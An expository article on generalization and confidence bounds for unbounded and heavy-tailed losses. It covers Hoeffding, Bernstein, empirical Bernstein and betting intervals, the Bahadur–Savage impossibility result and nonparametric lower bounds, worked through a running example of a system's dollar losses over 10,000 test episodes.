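# Generalization guarantees when the loss is unbounded or heavy-tailed

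## What a guarantee on average loss says

Statistical learning theory relates a predictor's performance on the data at hand to its performance on unseen data. Its basic result is the generalization bound, a theorem that limits how large the average loss over all future cases can be, given the average loss on a finite sample. Most of these theorems assume that no single loss can exceed a known maximum. Many losses that matter in practice have no maximum, or have one too large to be useful, and the question is what guarantees are still possible for them.

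A loss is a number that scores how badly a predictor did on one case, with zero as the best score. The predictor may be a classifier, a forecasting formula or a controller that acts through a whole episode; the theory needs only the number. Write ℓ(h, z) for the loss of predictor h on case z. The true average loss of h, which the literature also calls its risk, is the expected loss on a fresh case from the distribution that generates cases:

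R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)]

Nobody can compute R(h), because nobody knows that distribution. Anyone can compute the sample average loss, or empirical risk, over n observed cases:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)]

The guarantee relates the average loss on observed cases to the expected loss on future cases by assuming that all cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the test data come from January and the predictor will run in July under different conditions, or if ten of the recorded cases are views of the same accident, that assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds, even when the losses are bounded.

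### The form of the promise

Even independent draws can mislead. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give two reasons why a promise about future cases needs some slack. A random sample may happen to be uninformative (the same case could turn up over and over), and even a good sample is finite, so it misses fine details of the distribution. A failure probability δ allows for the unlucky sample, and an error margin ε allows for the missing detail. Together they give the standard form:

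with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ ε

Guarantees of this form are called probably approximately correct, or PAC. The idea comes from *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which studied how a program could learn logical rules from examples. Valiant's definition used a single tolerance for both the error and the probability of failure, though he remarked that two separate ones would be more precise. He illustrated it with an urn that holds marbles of a known number of types in unknown proportions. If there are ten types, his bound shows that about 2,920 draws are enough to see types that make up all but 1% of the urn, with at most a 1% chance of failure, whatever the proportions are. Valiant likewise required learning guarantees to hold for every distribution of examples.

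The probability δ in a PAC guarantee applies to the procedure of drawing a sample and stating a bound. If an evaluator repeated this procedure many times with fresh samples, at most a fraction δ of the bounds would be false. This δ is not the chance that the next case goes badly. When a bound is false, the guarantee doesn't limit how far off it is. Someone who has to warn others about losses may need only the upper bound, R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε, which can be easier to prove than a two-sided bound.

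Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, pose the problem of estimating a single mean in the same way. For a given sample size and δ, they look for the smallest ε that the estimate's error exceeds with probability at most δ. They prefer this to the older criterion, expected squared error, because an expected value may be a poor guide to the typical error when the errors are widely spread. They also require the bound to hold at the actual sample size, not only in the limit of infinitely many cases.

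### One predictor, or the best of many

So far the predictor h has been fixed before the sample is drawn. Its losses on the n cases are then independent draws from one distribution, and the task is to estimate that distribution's mean. An evaluator is in this situation when the test set played no part in building the predictor.

A guarantee that holds for each predictor separately can fail for a predictor chosen using the same data. Suppose 1,024 predictors each guess ten yes-or-no labels by flipping coins. Any one of them, named in advance, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that at least one does is about 63%, and a method that picks the best performer will then pick a predictor with a perfect score. A guarantee with a failure probability of about 0.001 for each predictor separately is therefore useless for the predictor that gets picked.

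The remedy is a uniform bound, which holds for every predictor in the hypothesis class (the set from which the method chooses) at once. Such a bound justifies empirical risk minimization, or ERM, the rule of choosing the predictor with the lowest sample average loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's argument takes one line. Suppose that every predictor's sample average lies within ε/2 of its true average, let ĥ be the choice of ERM, and let h be any other member of the class. Then

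R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h) + ε/2 ≤ R(h) + ε

where the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest sample average. The excess risk, meaning the true average loss of the chosen predictor minus that of the best one in the class, is at most ε.

For a finite class, the simplest way to get a uniform bound is to add up the failure probabilities. With 1,000 predictors and an overall allowance of 0.001, each predictor may fail with probability one in a million. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, we can use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds averages of quantities with a known range. The sample then has to be only about 1.9 times as large as for a single predictor with the same overall allowance. This increase is small only because the losses have an upper bound.

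Infinite classes need a measure of size other than the number of predictors they contain. *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* (2015), a set of lecture notes, covers the two usual ones. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of cases on which a class of yes-or-no predictors can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the losses of some predictor in the class can match random plus or minus signs assigned to the cases. For bounded losses, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between true and sample averages is at most of the order of the Rademacher complexity plus √(log(1/δ)/n) for all predictors in the class at once.

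### Losses with and without a ceiling

The simplest loss is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It is bounded, and its true average is the probability of an error. Much of the theory was developed around it. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, observe that most generalization bounds hold only for bounded losses, and that this assumption is usually unrelated to the statistics of the problem. Theorists assume boundedness so that the standard inequalities apply.

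Even in classification, the assumption that the loss is bounded often fails. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally hard, so practitioners minimize a smoother substitute such as the hinge loss or the logistic loss. Both grow without limit as a prediction becomes more confidently wrong, and *Improved generalization bounds for binary linear classification via isoperimetry* (2025) cites these losses as its main reason for studying unbounded losses.

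Squared error, the usual loss for predicting a number, is unbounded unless both the predictions and the targets are bounded. Squaring also magnifies large errors, so an error of 10 gives a loss of 100, and an error of 1,000 gives a loss of a million. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists squared error among the standard unbounded losses, along with absolute error and cross-entropy.

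Cross-entropy, or log loss, is the usual training loss of language models. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (roughly, the word) that actually came next. A model that gave the true token a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ incurs a loss of 100 bits, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) limits the loss by replacing each predicted probability p with (1 − α)p + α/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and α is a small constant. No token then has a probability below α/V, so no loss exceeds log₂(V/α). With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.01, the maximum is about 22 bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) does the same, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) refines the method by deriving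 a good α analytically, so that the constant drops out of the final bound. In each case, the guarantee covers the loss of the altered model, which differs slightly from the original.

Importance weighting can make a bounded loss unbounded. An evaluator who has data from one population and wants the average loss in another multiplies each loss by a weight, the ratio of the case's probability in the target population to its probability in the sampled one. If some kind of case is a thousand times more common in the target population, a 0–1 error on it counts as 1,000. Cortes and colleagues point out that even for common distributions these weighted losses may have no usable envelope, a single function with a finite average that lies above the loss of every predictor in the class. Their bounds assume a limit on a moment of the loss instead. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails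 via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) also assumes a moment condition rather than a bounded loss, and obtains a bound of the usual form, Rademacher complexity plus a term for δ.

Money and physical harm are the clearest cases. A repair bill or a court award has no natural maximum, and changing a formula does not reduce it. Total wealth or total population technically limits these losses, but the limit is far too high to be useful.

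### Moments and heavy tails

When the loss has no ceiling, the usual substitute is a limit on one of its moments. The p-th moment of a loss is the expected value of its p-th power, E[ℓᵖ]. The first moment is the true average loss, and the second is the mean squared loss. Higher moments give large losses more weight. A loss of $1,000 counts as a thousand in the average and as a million in the second moment. The variance is the second moment minus the square of the average, and the standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance. If a moment is finite, so are all the lower ones.

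A stronger condition is that the exponential moment E[exp(λℓ)] is finite for some λ > 0. This requires the probability of large losses to fall at least exponentially fast. A loss is heavy-tailed if E[exp(λℓ)] is infinite for every λ > 0.

The Pareto distribution is the standard example. A Pareto loss has a smallest value m and a tail index a, and it exceeds a threshold t, for any t above m, with probability (m/t)ᵃ. Doubling the threshold always divides that probability by 2ᵃ, no matter how far out the threshold already is. For a Gaussian, each further step outward cuts the probability by a larger factor than the step before. With a = 3 and m = $57.74, the Pareto loss has an average of $86.60 and a standard deviation of $50, and so it can stand beside a Gaussian with the same two values. (The Gaussian puts about 4% of its probability below zero, which no real loss could do; only its upper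 tail matters for the comparison.)

| | Gaussian | Pareto, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $86.60 | $86.60 |
| Standard deviation | $50 | $50 |
| Expected number above $150, in 10,000 draws | 1,020 | 570 |
| Above $200 | 117 | 241 |
| Above $300 | 0.1 | 71 |
| Above $500 | less than 10⁻¹² | 15 |
| Above $1,000 | less than 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1.9 |
| Finite moments | all | those with p below 3 |
| Exponential moments | finite | infinite |

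The Pareto loss exceeds $150 less often than the Gaussian loss does. At high enough thresholds the order reverses, and the gap then becomes enormous. Someone who knew only the average, the standard deviation and how often moderately large losses occur could easily mistake the Pareto loss for the safer one.

The entry on finite moments follows from the formula for the p-th moment of a non-negative loss, which is the integral, over all thresholds t, of p·tᵖ⁻¹ times the probability of exceeding t. For this Pareto loss that product scales like tᵖ⁻⁴ at large t, so the integral converges only when p is below 3. In general, a Pareto loss has finite moments only for p below its tail index. Its variance is therefore infinite when the index is 2 or less, and its true average is also infinite when the index is 1 or less.

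### The running example

An evaluator runs a finished system through 10,000 independent test episodes and records a non-negative dollar loss for each. Nobody used these episodes to build or select the system, so we can treat it as one fixed predictor. The evaluator is willing to assume, based on something other than the sample, that the mean squared loss is at most 10,000 squared dollars. The allowed failure probability is δ = 0.001. What can the evaluator guarantee about the true average loss?

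The assumption that the mean squared loss is at most 10,000 squared dollars limits the average loss before any episodes are observed. Neither the variance nor the square of the average loss can exceed the mean squared loss, so the standard deviation and the true average are each at most $100. A guarantee that the average loss is "no more than $120 an episode" would therefore add nothing to the assumption. A single loss can still be any size, as long as large losses are rare enough. For example, a loss of $1 million is compatible with the assumption if it occurs no more than once in 100 million episodes.

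The central limit theorem justifies the Gaussian approximation that many evaluators would use here only in the limit of infinitely many episodes, and at 10,000 the approximation can be badly wrong. The standard deviation of an average of 10,000 independent losses is at most $100/√10,000, or $1. A Gaussian quantity stays within 3.29 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.999, so the approximation gives a margin of $3.29 on either side of the sample average. But a system that loses $100,000 in one episode out of a million and nothing in the rest has a mean squared loss of exactly 10,000 and a true average loss of ten cents. About 1% of samples will contain at least one of these losses, which makes the sample average $10 or more, so the margin fails about ten times as often as δ allows. In those samples the evaluator errs on the side of caution by reporting too high an average. In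 the other 99% the recorded average is exactly zero, and nothing in the sample shows that a $100,000 loss is possible.

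## When the loss has a known ceiling: what the width of the range costs

With a known ceiling on the loss, an evaluator can issue a guarantee without knowing anything else about the distribution. Suppose that every possible loss lies between 0 and B dollars, and that B comes from outside the sample, for example from a contract that limits liability. Write R and R̂ for the true and sample average loss of one fixed predictor. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that, for n independent losses and any ε > 0,

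P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²/B²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the margin for a given sample size, and the sample size for a given margin:

ε = B·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

n = B²·ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

The margin is proportional to B, and the sample size needed for a given margin is proportional to B². In the running example, with 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.001, the margin is about $19.50 if B is $1,000, $1,950 if B is $100,000 and $195,000 if B is $10 million. Reducing the margin to $10 would take about 38,000, 380 million and 3.8 trillion episodes, respectively. Once B is above about $5,130, the margin is larger than the $100 limit on the true average that the evaluator has already assumed.

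### Where the proof needs the interval

The proof starts from Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity exceeds a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Apply this to the exponential of λ times the summed deviations, Σ(ℓᵢ − R), for some λ > 0. Because the losses are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, and so

P(R̂ − R ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · (E[exp(λ(ℓ − R))])ⁿ

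This holds for any loss, but it is useless when the expectation on the right is infinite, as it is for a heavy-tailed loss at every λ > 0. Hoeffding's lemma limits that expectation, and this is the line that uses the interval:

E[exp(λ(ℓ − R))] ≤ exp(λ²B²/8)  **(needs 0 ≤ ℓ ≤ B)**

To prove the lemma, note that the graph of an exponential function curves upward. Between 0 and B it therefore lies below the straight line that joins its two endpoints, a step that Iwen and Swearingen (2015), in *Lecture 15*, also take:

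exp(λℓ) ≤ (1 − ℓ/B) + (ℓ/B)·exp(λB)

Taking expected values gives E[exp(λℓ)] ≤ 1 − p + p·exp(λB), where p = R/B. The right-hand side is the exponential moment of a loss that equals B with probability p and 0 otherwise, so no loss with the same average and ceiling has a larger exponential moment.

To finish the proof, let u = λB and g(u) = ln(1 − p + p·eᵘ) − pu. Both g and its first derivative are zero at u = 0. The second derivative has the form q(1 − q) with q between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/4, and Taylor's theorem gives g(u) ≤ u²/8. Exponentiating gives the lemma's bound, exp(λ²B²/8). This is the exponential moment of a mean-zero Gaussian with standard deviation B/2, which is why UBC's *concentration*, a set of lecture notes, calls a variable confined to an interval of length B sub-Gaussian with parameter B/2.

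The two inequalities together bound the probability by exp(−λnε + nλ²B²/8). Choosing λ = 4ε/B² minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2nε²/B²). The same argument covers deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

The exponential curve rises above the straight line beyond B, so the proof fails if any possible loss exceeds B, however improbable. Some restriction is unavoidable because of an impossibility theorem of Bahadur and Savage, and *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (Jain, Hickernell and colleagues, 2026) describes a known interval as a way around it. Given the interval, the worst-case bound can be tightened only a little. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Talagrand inserted certain missing factors into two of them.

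### The same width in uniform bounds

A uniform bound has to limit the largest gap in the hypothesis class, f = max over h of (R(h) − R̂(h)). This is not an average of independent terms, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. McDiarmid's inequality (1989) does. It covers any function f of n independent cases with bounded differences, meaning that replacing the k-th case by another, with the others fixed, never changes f by more than a constant cₖ. Then

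P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²))

If losses lie between 0 and B, replacing one case changes each predictor's sample average by at most B/n, and so changes the largest gap by at most B/n. The squared constants add up to B²/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every predictor in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + E[f] + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The expected largest gap E[f] is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, so the richness of the class affects only that term. The width B affects both. It multiplies the last term, which comes to $1,860 in the running example if B is $100,000, and the Rademacher complexity is itself in dollars and doubles if every loss doubles. Without a ceiling there is no valid cₖ, because one new case can move the sample average by any amount. (The moment-based bound in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL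 Tensorization* avoids this condition, but only for deviations in one direction.)

### Bernstein's inequality

Hoeffding's lemma must hold even when the loss is 0 or B with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of B/2. With B = $100,000 that is $50,000, while the standard deviation in the running example is at most $100. An inequality that uses the variance can be much tighter.

Bernstein's inequality changes only the line about the exponential moment. Expand exp(λ(ℓ − R)) as a power series. The linear term has mean zero, and the quadratic term has mean λ²σ²/2. Since no deviation is larger than B, the k-th power of a deviation is at most Bᵏ⁻² times its square, which limits the remaining terms. Summing them gives

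E[exp(λ(ℓ − R))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2(1 − λB/3))) for 0 < λ < 3/B

Choosing λ as before then leads to the following margin, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|R̂ − R| ≤ √(2σ²·ln(2/δ)/n) + B·ln(2/δ)/(3n)

Maurer and Pontil (2009) state the one-sided form as Bennett's inequality in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. The width is now in a term that shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. With σ = $100 and B = $100,000, the σ term is $3.90 and the B term is $25.34, so the margin is about $29 instead of $1,950. A margin of $10 would take about 32,000 episodes instead of 380 million.

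In Bernstein's inequality, the ceiling term exceeds the variance term once B is above about $15,400, and it grows in proportion to B. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a margin of σ/√(nδ), or $31.6, whatever the ceiling is. For this sample size and failure probability, Bernstein's inequality therefore gives a smaller margin only if the evaluator can justify a ceiling below about $109,000.

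### When the variance is unknown

An evaluator may know a ceiling but have no defensible limit on the variance. Putting the sample variance V into Bernstein's inequality in place of σ² is not valid, because a sample that happens to miss the rare large losses also understates the variance. Maurer and Pontil therefore prove a separate bound on the standard deviation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value exceeds the sample value by no more than B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). Combining this with Bernstein's inequality, and dividing δ among the events that could go wrong, gives the empirical Bernstein bound. In two-sided form it is

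|R̂ − R| ≤ √(2V·ln(4/δ)/n) + 7B·ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The constant 7/3 is the 1/3 from Bernstein's inequality plus 2 for the uncertainty about the standard deviation, so most of the ceiling term comes from that uncertainty. The table gives the margins for the running example with a standard deviation of $100, which the evaluator either assumes as an upper limit (Bernstein) or calculates from the sample (empirical Bernstein).

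| Ceiling B | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $19.5 | $4.2 | $6.0 |
| $100,000 | $1,950 | $29 | $198 |
| $10 million | $195,000 | $2,540 | $19,400 |

Maurer and Pontil extend their empirical Bernstein bound to whole hypothesis classes. Its margin is narrower for predictors whose losses vary less, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives every predictor in the class the same margin. They use this difference in a method called sample variance penalization, which chooses the predictor with the lowest sum of sample average loss and a multiple of √(V/n). If a best predictor in the class has zero variance, the method's excess risk falls like 1/n. They also construct such a case where the excess risk of ERM cannot fall faster than 1/√n.

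### Betting intervals

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get narrower intervals by a different route. Divide all losses by B, so that each observation xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. For every candidate value m of the true mean, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against m. Before each observation the gambler chooses a stake λᵢ, using only the earlier observations, and the observation then multiplies the gambler's capital by

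1 + λᵢ·(xᵢ − m)

A positive stake is a bet that the mean is above m, and a negative stake is a bet that it is below. If m is the true mean, the game is fair and the expected capital stays at $1 whatever the gambler does. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of bets, then implies that the capital has at most a δ chance of ever reaching $1/δ. The confidence interval is the set of values of m for which the capital has not reached $1/δ. Because the guarantee covers the whole sequence, an evaluator can stop testing at any point.

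The ceiling limits how much the gambler can stake, because capital must not become negative. This keeps λᵢ between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m. When the loss is measured in dollars with ceiling B, the lower limit is −1/(B − m). The higher the ceiling, the less the gambler can stake on the mean being below m, so the harder it is to rule out high values of the true average loss.

Hoeffding's inequality corresponds to a worse version of this game. It multiplies the capital by exp(λ(xᵢ − m) − λ²/8) at each step, with a fixed λ. When m is the true mean, the expected value of this factor is at most 1 by Hoeffding's lemma, and it is usually less, so the odds are usually against the gambler. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas remove this disadvantage by making the game exactly fair, and they adapt the stakes to the variance seen so far. Their hedged method splits the capital between a gambler who bets on a mean above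 m and one who bets on a mean below it. As a safeguard, they cap each stake at a fixed fraction of the permitted maximum, and suggest 1/2 or 3/4.

For large samples, the half-width approaches σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), as it does for Bernstein's inequality when the variance is known. Maurer and Pontil's interval has the same limit but with ln(4/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), which makes it only about 4% wider at δ = 0.001, so the practical gain is at moderate sample sizes. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, the hedged intervals were about as wide as the alternatives for fair coin flips, which have the largest variance possible for data with that range, and clearly narrower for skewed data with a small variance.

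Jain and colleagues tested the method on numerical integration, using four functions with values between 0 and 1 and budgets from 256 to 65,536 evaluations. At 95% confidence, the hedged intervals were narrower than Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's own empirical Bernstein intervals about 92% of the time. Intervals based on the central limit theorem were narrower still in 99.6% of cases, but their coverage is guaranteed only as the number of evaluations goes to infinity. The functions' values covered much of the range from 0 to 1, whereas in the running example with B = $100,000 the standard deviation is at most a thousandth of the range. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how large the gain would be there.

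### Why the ceiling never drops out

Suppose an evaluator knows only that no loss exceeds $100,000, and that all 10,000 recorded losses are zero. A system that loses $100,000 with probability 0.00069, and otherwise nothing, produces such a sample with probability (1 − 0.00069)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.001. Its true average loss is $69. If a method reported an upper limit of, say, $50 on an all-zero sample, it would be wrong about a system with an average of $60 more often than δ allows. No valid method can therefore report less than about $69 here, or in general less than about

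B·ln(1/δ)/n

On the same sample, the upper limit is $1,950 with Hoeffding's inequality, $194 with empirical Bernstein, and about $100 with hedged betting when stakes can be up to 3/4 of the maximum. Better inequalities can reduce the constant in front of B·ln(1/δ)/n but cannot remove the term.

A limit on the variance rules out the system in this example, whose standard deviation is about $2,600. The ceiling in Bernstein's inequality then limits how far a rare large loss can push the sample average above the true average. For example, one loss of $100,000 among 10,000 episodes raises the sample average by $10. Someone who needs only an upper bound on the true average of a non-negative loss doesn't need this protection, so they can use the variance limit without a ceiling.

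### Ceilings that do not support the guarantee

The most serious misuse is to take the largest observed loss as B. All the bounds above require B to limit every possible loss, but the sample maximum limits only the observed ones. Suppose a different system from the running example usually loses between $0 and $100, with an average of $50, but loses $1 million in one episode out of 20,000. Its true average loss is about $100. Roughly 61% of samples of 10,000 episodes contain no million-dollar loss. In those samples the maximum is about $100, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of about $2, and the evaluator wrongly reports that the true average is at most about $52. The bound therefore fails in roughly 61% of samples, although its stated failure probability is 0.1%.

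A reader can often spot this error from the report. The ceiling equals the largest recorded loss, or that loss rounded up, with no justification that could have been given before the test. The ceiling also tends to rise when new data arrive.

A ceiling can also be correct but so high that the bound is vacuous. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an extreme example. It derives a lower bound on the average return (the total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) of a new policy, a rule for choosing actions, using only records of an older policy. This requires importance weights, which can become enormous because each is a product of one ratio per time step. In a simplified, 20-step version of mountain car, a standard control problem, the largest possible weighted return was more than a billion, but the largest among 100,000 recorded runs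 was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the average return, and Maurer and Pontil's gave −129,703. Both bounds are true but useless, because the average return cannot be negative. Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest observed value instead of the ceiling, gave 0.055. Thomas and colleagues reached 0.154 by clipping the weighted returns at a threshold chosen from a separate part of the data.

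Anderson's inequality can validly use the observed maximum when the goal is a lower bound on an average, because ignoring unseen large values only lowers the estimate. For losses, the same method gives a lower bound on the true average, but not the upper bound that someone worried about large losses needs.

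## Why no guarantee exists without an assumption about large losses

When an evaluator cannot justify a ceiling on the loss, no method can use only the recorded losses and δ to give a valid upper limit on the true average loss, even a wide one. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this for every sample size in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. The sample can miss a loss that is rare but large enough to dominate the average.

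### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about a family of distributions, namely all those that the evaluator regards as possible. *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level*, a set of lecture notes, gives three conditions on the family:

1. Every distribution in the family has a finite mean.
2. Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the family.
3. Mixing two members gives another member. If P and H are in the family, so is the distribution that draws from H with probability q and from P otherwise.

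Suppose n independent cases come from an unknown member of such a family. Any test that rejects a true hypothesis about the mean with probability at most δ also rejects a false one with probability at most δ, so it is no better than rejecting at random. A confidence interval whose endpoints are always finite has an arbitrarily small chance of containing the true mean for some members of the family. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, treat these failures of tests and intervals as two kinds of impossibility and trace both to Bahadur and Savage.

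One construction proves both results. Suppose that a method's intervals contain the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every member of the family. Take any member P, with mean R, and any other number M. For a small probability q, condition 2 supplies a distribution H with mean

h = R + (M − R)/q

and condition 3 puts the mixture Q = (1 − q)P + qH in the family. Its mean is (1 − q)R + qh, which equals M. A sample of n cases from Q contains nothing from H with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and it then has the same distribution as a sample from P. Since the interval may miss M in at most a fraction δ of samples from Q,

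(1 − q)ⁿ · P(interval misses M, under P) ≤ P(interval misses M, under Q) ≤ δ

As q shrinks towards zero, the mean h becomes enormous, but h does not appear in the inequality, and (1 − q)ⁿ approaches 1. So even when the data come from P, whose mean is R, the interval misses M with probability at most δ. This holds for every M, however large, which is impossible for an interval with finite endpoints. The proof for tests is the same, with "the test rejects the mean M" in place of "the interval misses M".

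Non-negative losses violate condition 2, because their mean cannot be negative. But the construction still works for every M above R, since h is then positive. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) shows that an upper limit valid for every non-negative loss with a finite mean must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.001, a valid method would have to return an infinite limit on at least 99.9% of samples, even for a system whose loss never exceeds a dollar.

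### What 10,000 episodes can miss

Suppose that a system loses $100 million in one episode out of 100,000, and otherwise loses between $0 and $100, with an average of $50. The probability that 10,000 episodes contain no $100 million loss is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

The rare loss adds $1,000 ($100 million × 0.00001) to the true average, bringing it to about $1,050. In about 90% of samples, the evaluator sees exactly what a harmless system averaging $50 would produce.

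A larger test does not solve the problem. It takes about 690,000 episodes to reduce the chance of missing this particular loss to 0.001. By then the concern is a loss ten or a hundred times rarer and correspondingly larger. Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation*, makes the point with an event of probability 1/n². For n = 10,000 that is one in 100 million. The sample misses such an event 99.99% of the time, and a loss of $100 billion at that probability would again add $1,000. (The median does not have this problem, as Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, point out, because rare extreme values hardly move it.)

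### Lower limits exist, upper limits do not

A rare event can raise the average of a non-negative loss without limit but can lower it only slightly. At most, the event replaces an ordinary loss with zero, which lowers the average by about a fraction q if the event has probability q. A useful lower confidence limit on the true average therefore needs no assumption about large losses.

Markov's inequality gives a lower bound on the expected loss R. The sample average R̂ exceeds R/δ with probability at most δ, so R is at least δ·R̂ with probability at least 1 − δ. If the sample average is $80 and δ = 0.001, this bound is eight cents. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026) derives a slightly better bound, the sum of the losses times 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n), where n is the number of episodes, but for 10,000 episodes this is still about eight cents. The worst case for both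 bounds is a system that nearly always loses nothing and occasionally loses a large amount.

Using the individual losses instead of only their average gives much better limits. Gat uses the fact that the mean of a non-negative loss is the integral, over all thresholds, of the probability of exceeding the threshold. The sample provides lower limits on all these probabilities at once, and integrating them gives a lower limit on the mean. The simplest version subtracts about √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from every observed frequency. In the running example that is 1.86 percentage points, so the method in effect counts the largest 1.86% of losses as zero. For the Pareto loss with tail index 3 and an average of $86.60, a typical sample would give a lower limit of about $80.50.

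Gat applied the method to a disputed survey of violent deaths in Iraq. In 47 clusters of households, deaths averaged 6.4 each, and the usual Gaussian formula gave a 97.5% lower limit of 4.0. Critics doubted that the formula was valid for such skewed counts. Two versions of Gat's method gave lower limits of 2.3 and 2.8, assuming only that the clusters were independent draws and that counts cannot be negative. Gat's limit also never falls when an observation rises, whereas the Gaussian limit can. If the cost of one episode out of 10,000 rises to $1 million, the sample average rises by $100, but its estimated standard error also rises by nearly $100, so the Gaussian 99.9% lower limit falls by about $200.

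Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, obtain sharper lower limits, again assuming nothing about moments or tails. One of their tests resembles the betting game for bounded losses. It tests whether the mean is at most m by considering a gambler who stakes a constant fraction t of the capital, so that a loss x multiplies the capital by 1 − t + t·x/m. The p-value is 1 divided by the largest final capital that any t between 0 and 1 would have produced. Choosing t after seeing the data would normally make a test invalid, but Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that this one is valid. Zhu and Duchi proved the conjecture, as did Ming, Shen and Wang independently in 2026. Zhu and Duchi also extend the exact test for binomial proportions to all non-negative data, and show that the smaller of the two tests' p-values is itself a valid p-value. In their experiments, this combination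 detected means above m substantially more often than earlier valid methods.

The betting game also shows why nobody can do the same for upper limits. A gambler who bets that the mean is above m can't go bankrupt from a huge observed loss, because it increases the capital. When the gambler bets that the mean is below m, the largest permitted stake shrinks as the ceiling on the loss rises, and it is zero if there is no ceiling.

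Zhu and Duchi mention certifying that average spending stays within a budget as a possible application. Their test can show that average spending exceeds the budget, but failing to show this does not certify that spending is within budget. Similarly, a safety evaluator can use the lower limit to prove that a system's average loss is too high for deployment, but needs an upper limit to justify deploying it.

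### A finite variance and a bounded variance

Assuming only that the variance is finite, as the central limit theorem does, is not enough for a guarantee. The set of distributions with finite variance satisfies all three of Bahadur and Savage's conditions, and so does the set of distributions whose moments are all finite. Every system with a largest possible loss has a finite variance, so the assumption excludes none of the dangerous cases in this section. The system with the $100 million loss, for example, has a mean squared loss of about 10¹¹ squared dollars.

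A numerical bound on the mean squared loss rules out rare losses large enough to change the average much. If the bound is 10,000, an event with probability q that costs x dollars must satisfy q·x² ≤ 10,000. The event can therefore cost at most 100/√q dollars and add at most 100·√q dollars to the average. For example, an event with probability 1 in 100,000 can cost at most about $31,600 and add at most about $0.32.

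| Probability of the event | Chance that 10,000 episodes miss it | Cost that would add $1,000 to the average | Highest cost if the mean squared loss is at most 10,000 | Most it can then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | $1 million | $3,160 | $3.16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | $10 million | $10,000 | $1.00 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | $100 million | $31,600 | $0.32 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | $1 billion | $100,000 | $0.10 |
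| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | $100 billion | $1 million | $0.01 |

Without an assumption about large losses, the rarest events are the most worrying, because the sample nearly always misses them and the loss on them can be arbitrarily large. Such an assumption limits how much an event can add to the expected loss, and the limit shrinks as the event becomes rarer.

A limit of 10,000 on the mean squared loss breaks the theorem's condition 2, because no distribution in the family can have a mean above $100. A limit on the variance alone allows any mean but breaks condition 3. Mixing in a distribution whose mean is far away adds variance that grows with the square of the distance, so the mixture exceeds the limit and is outside the family.

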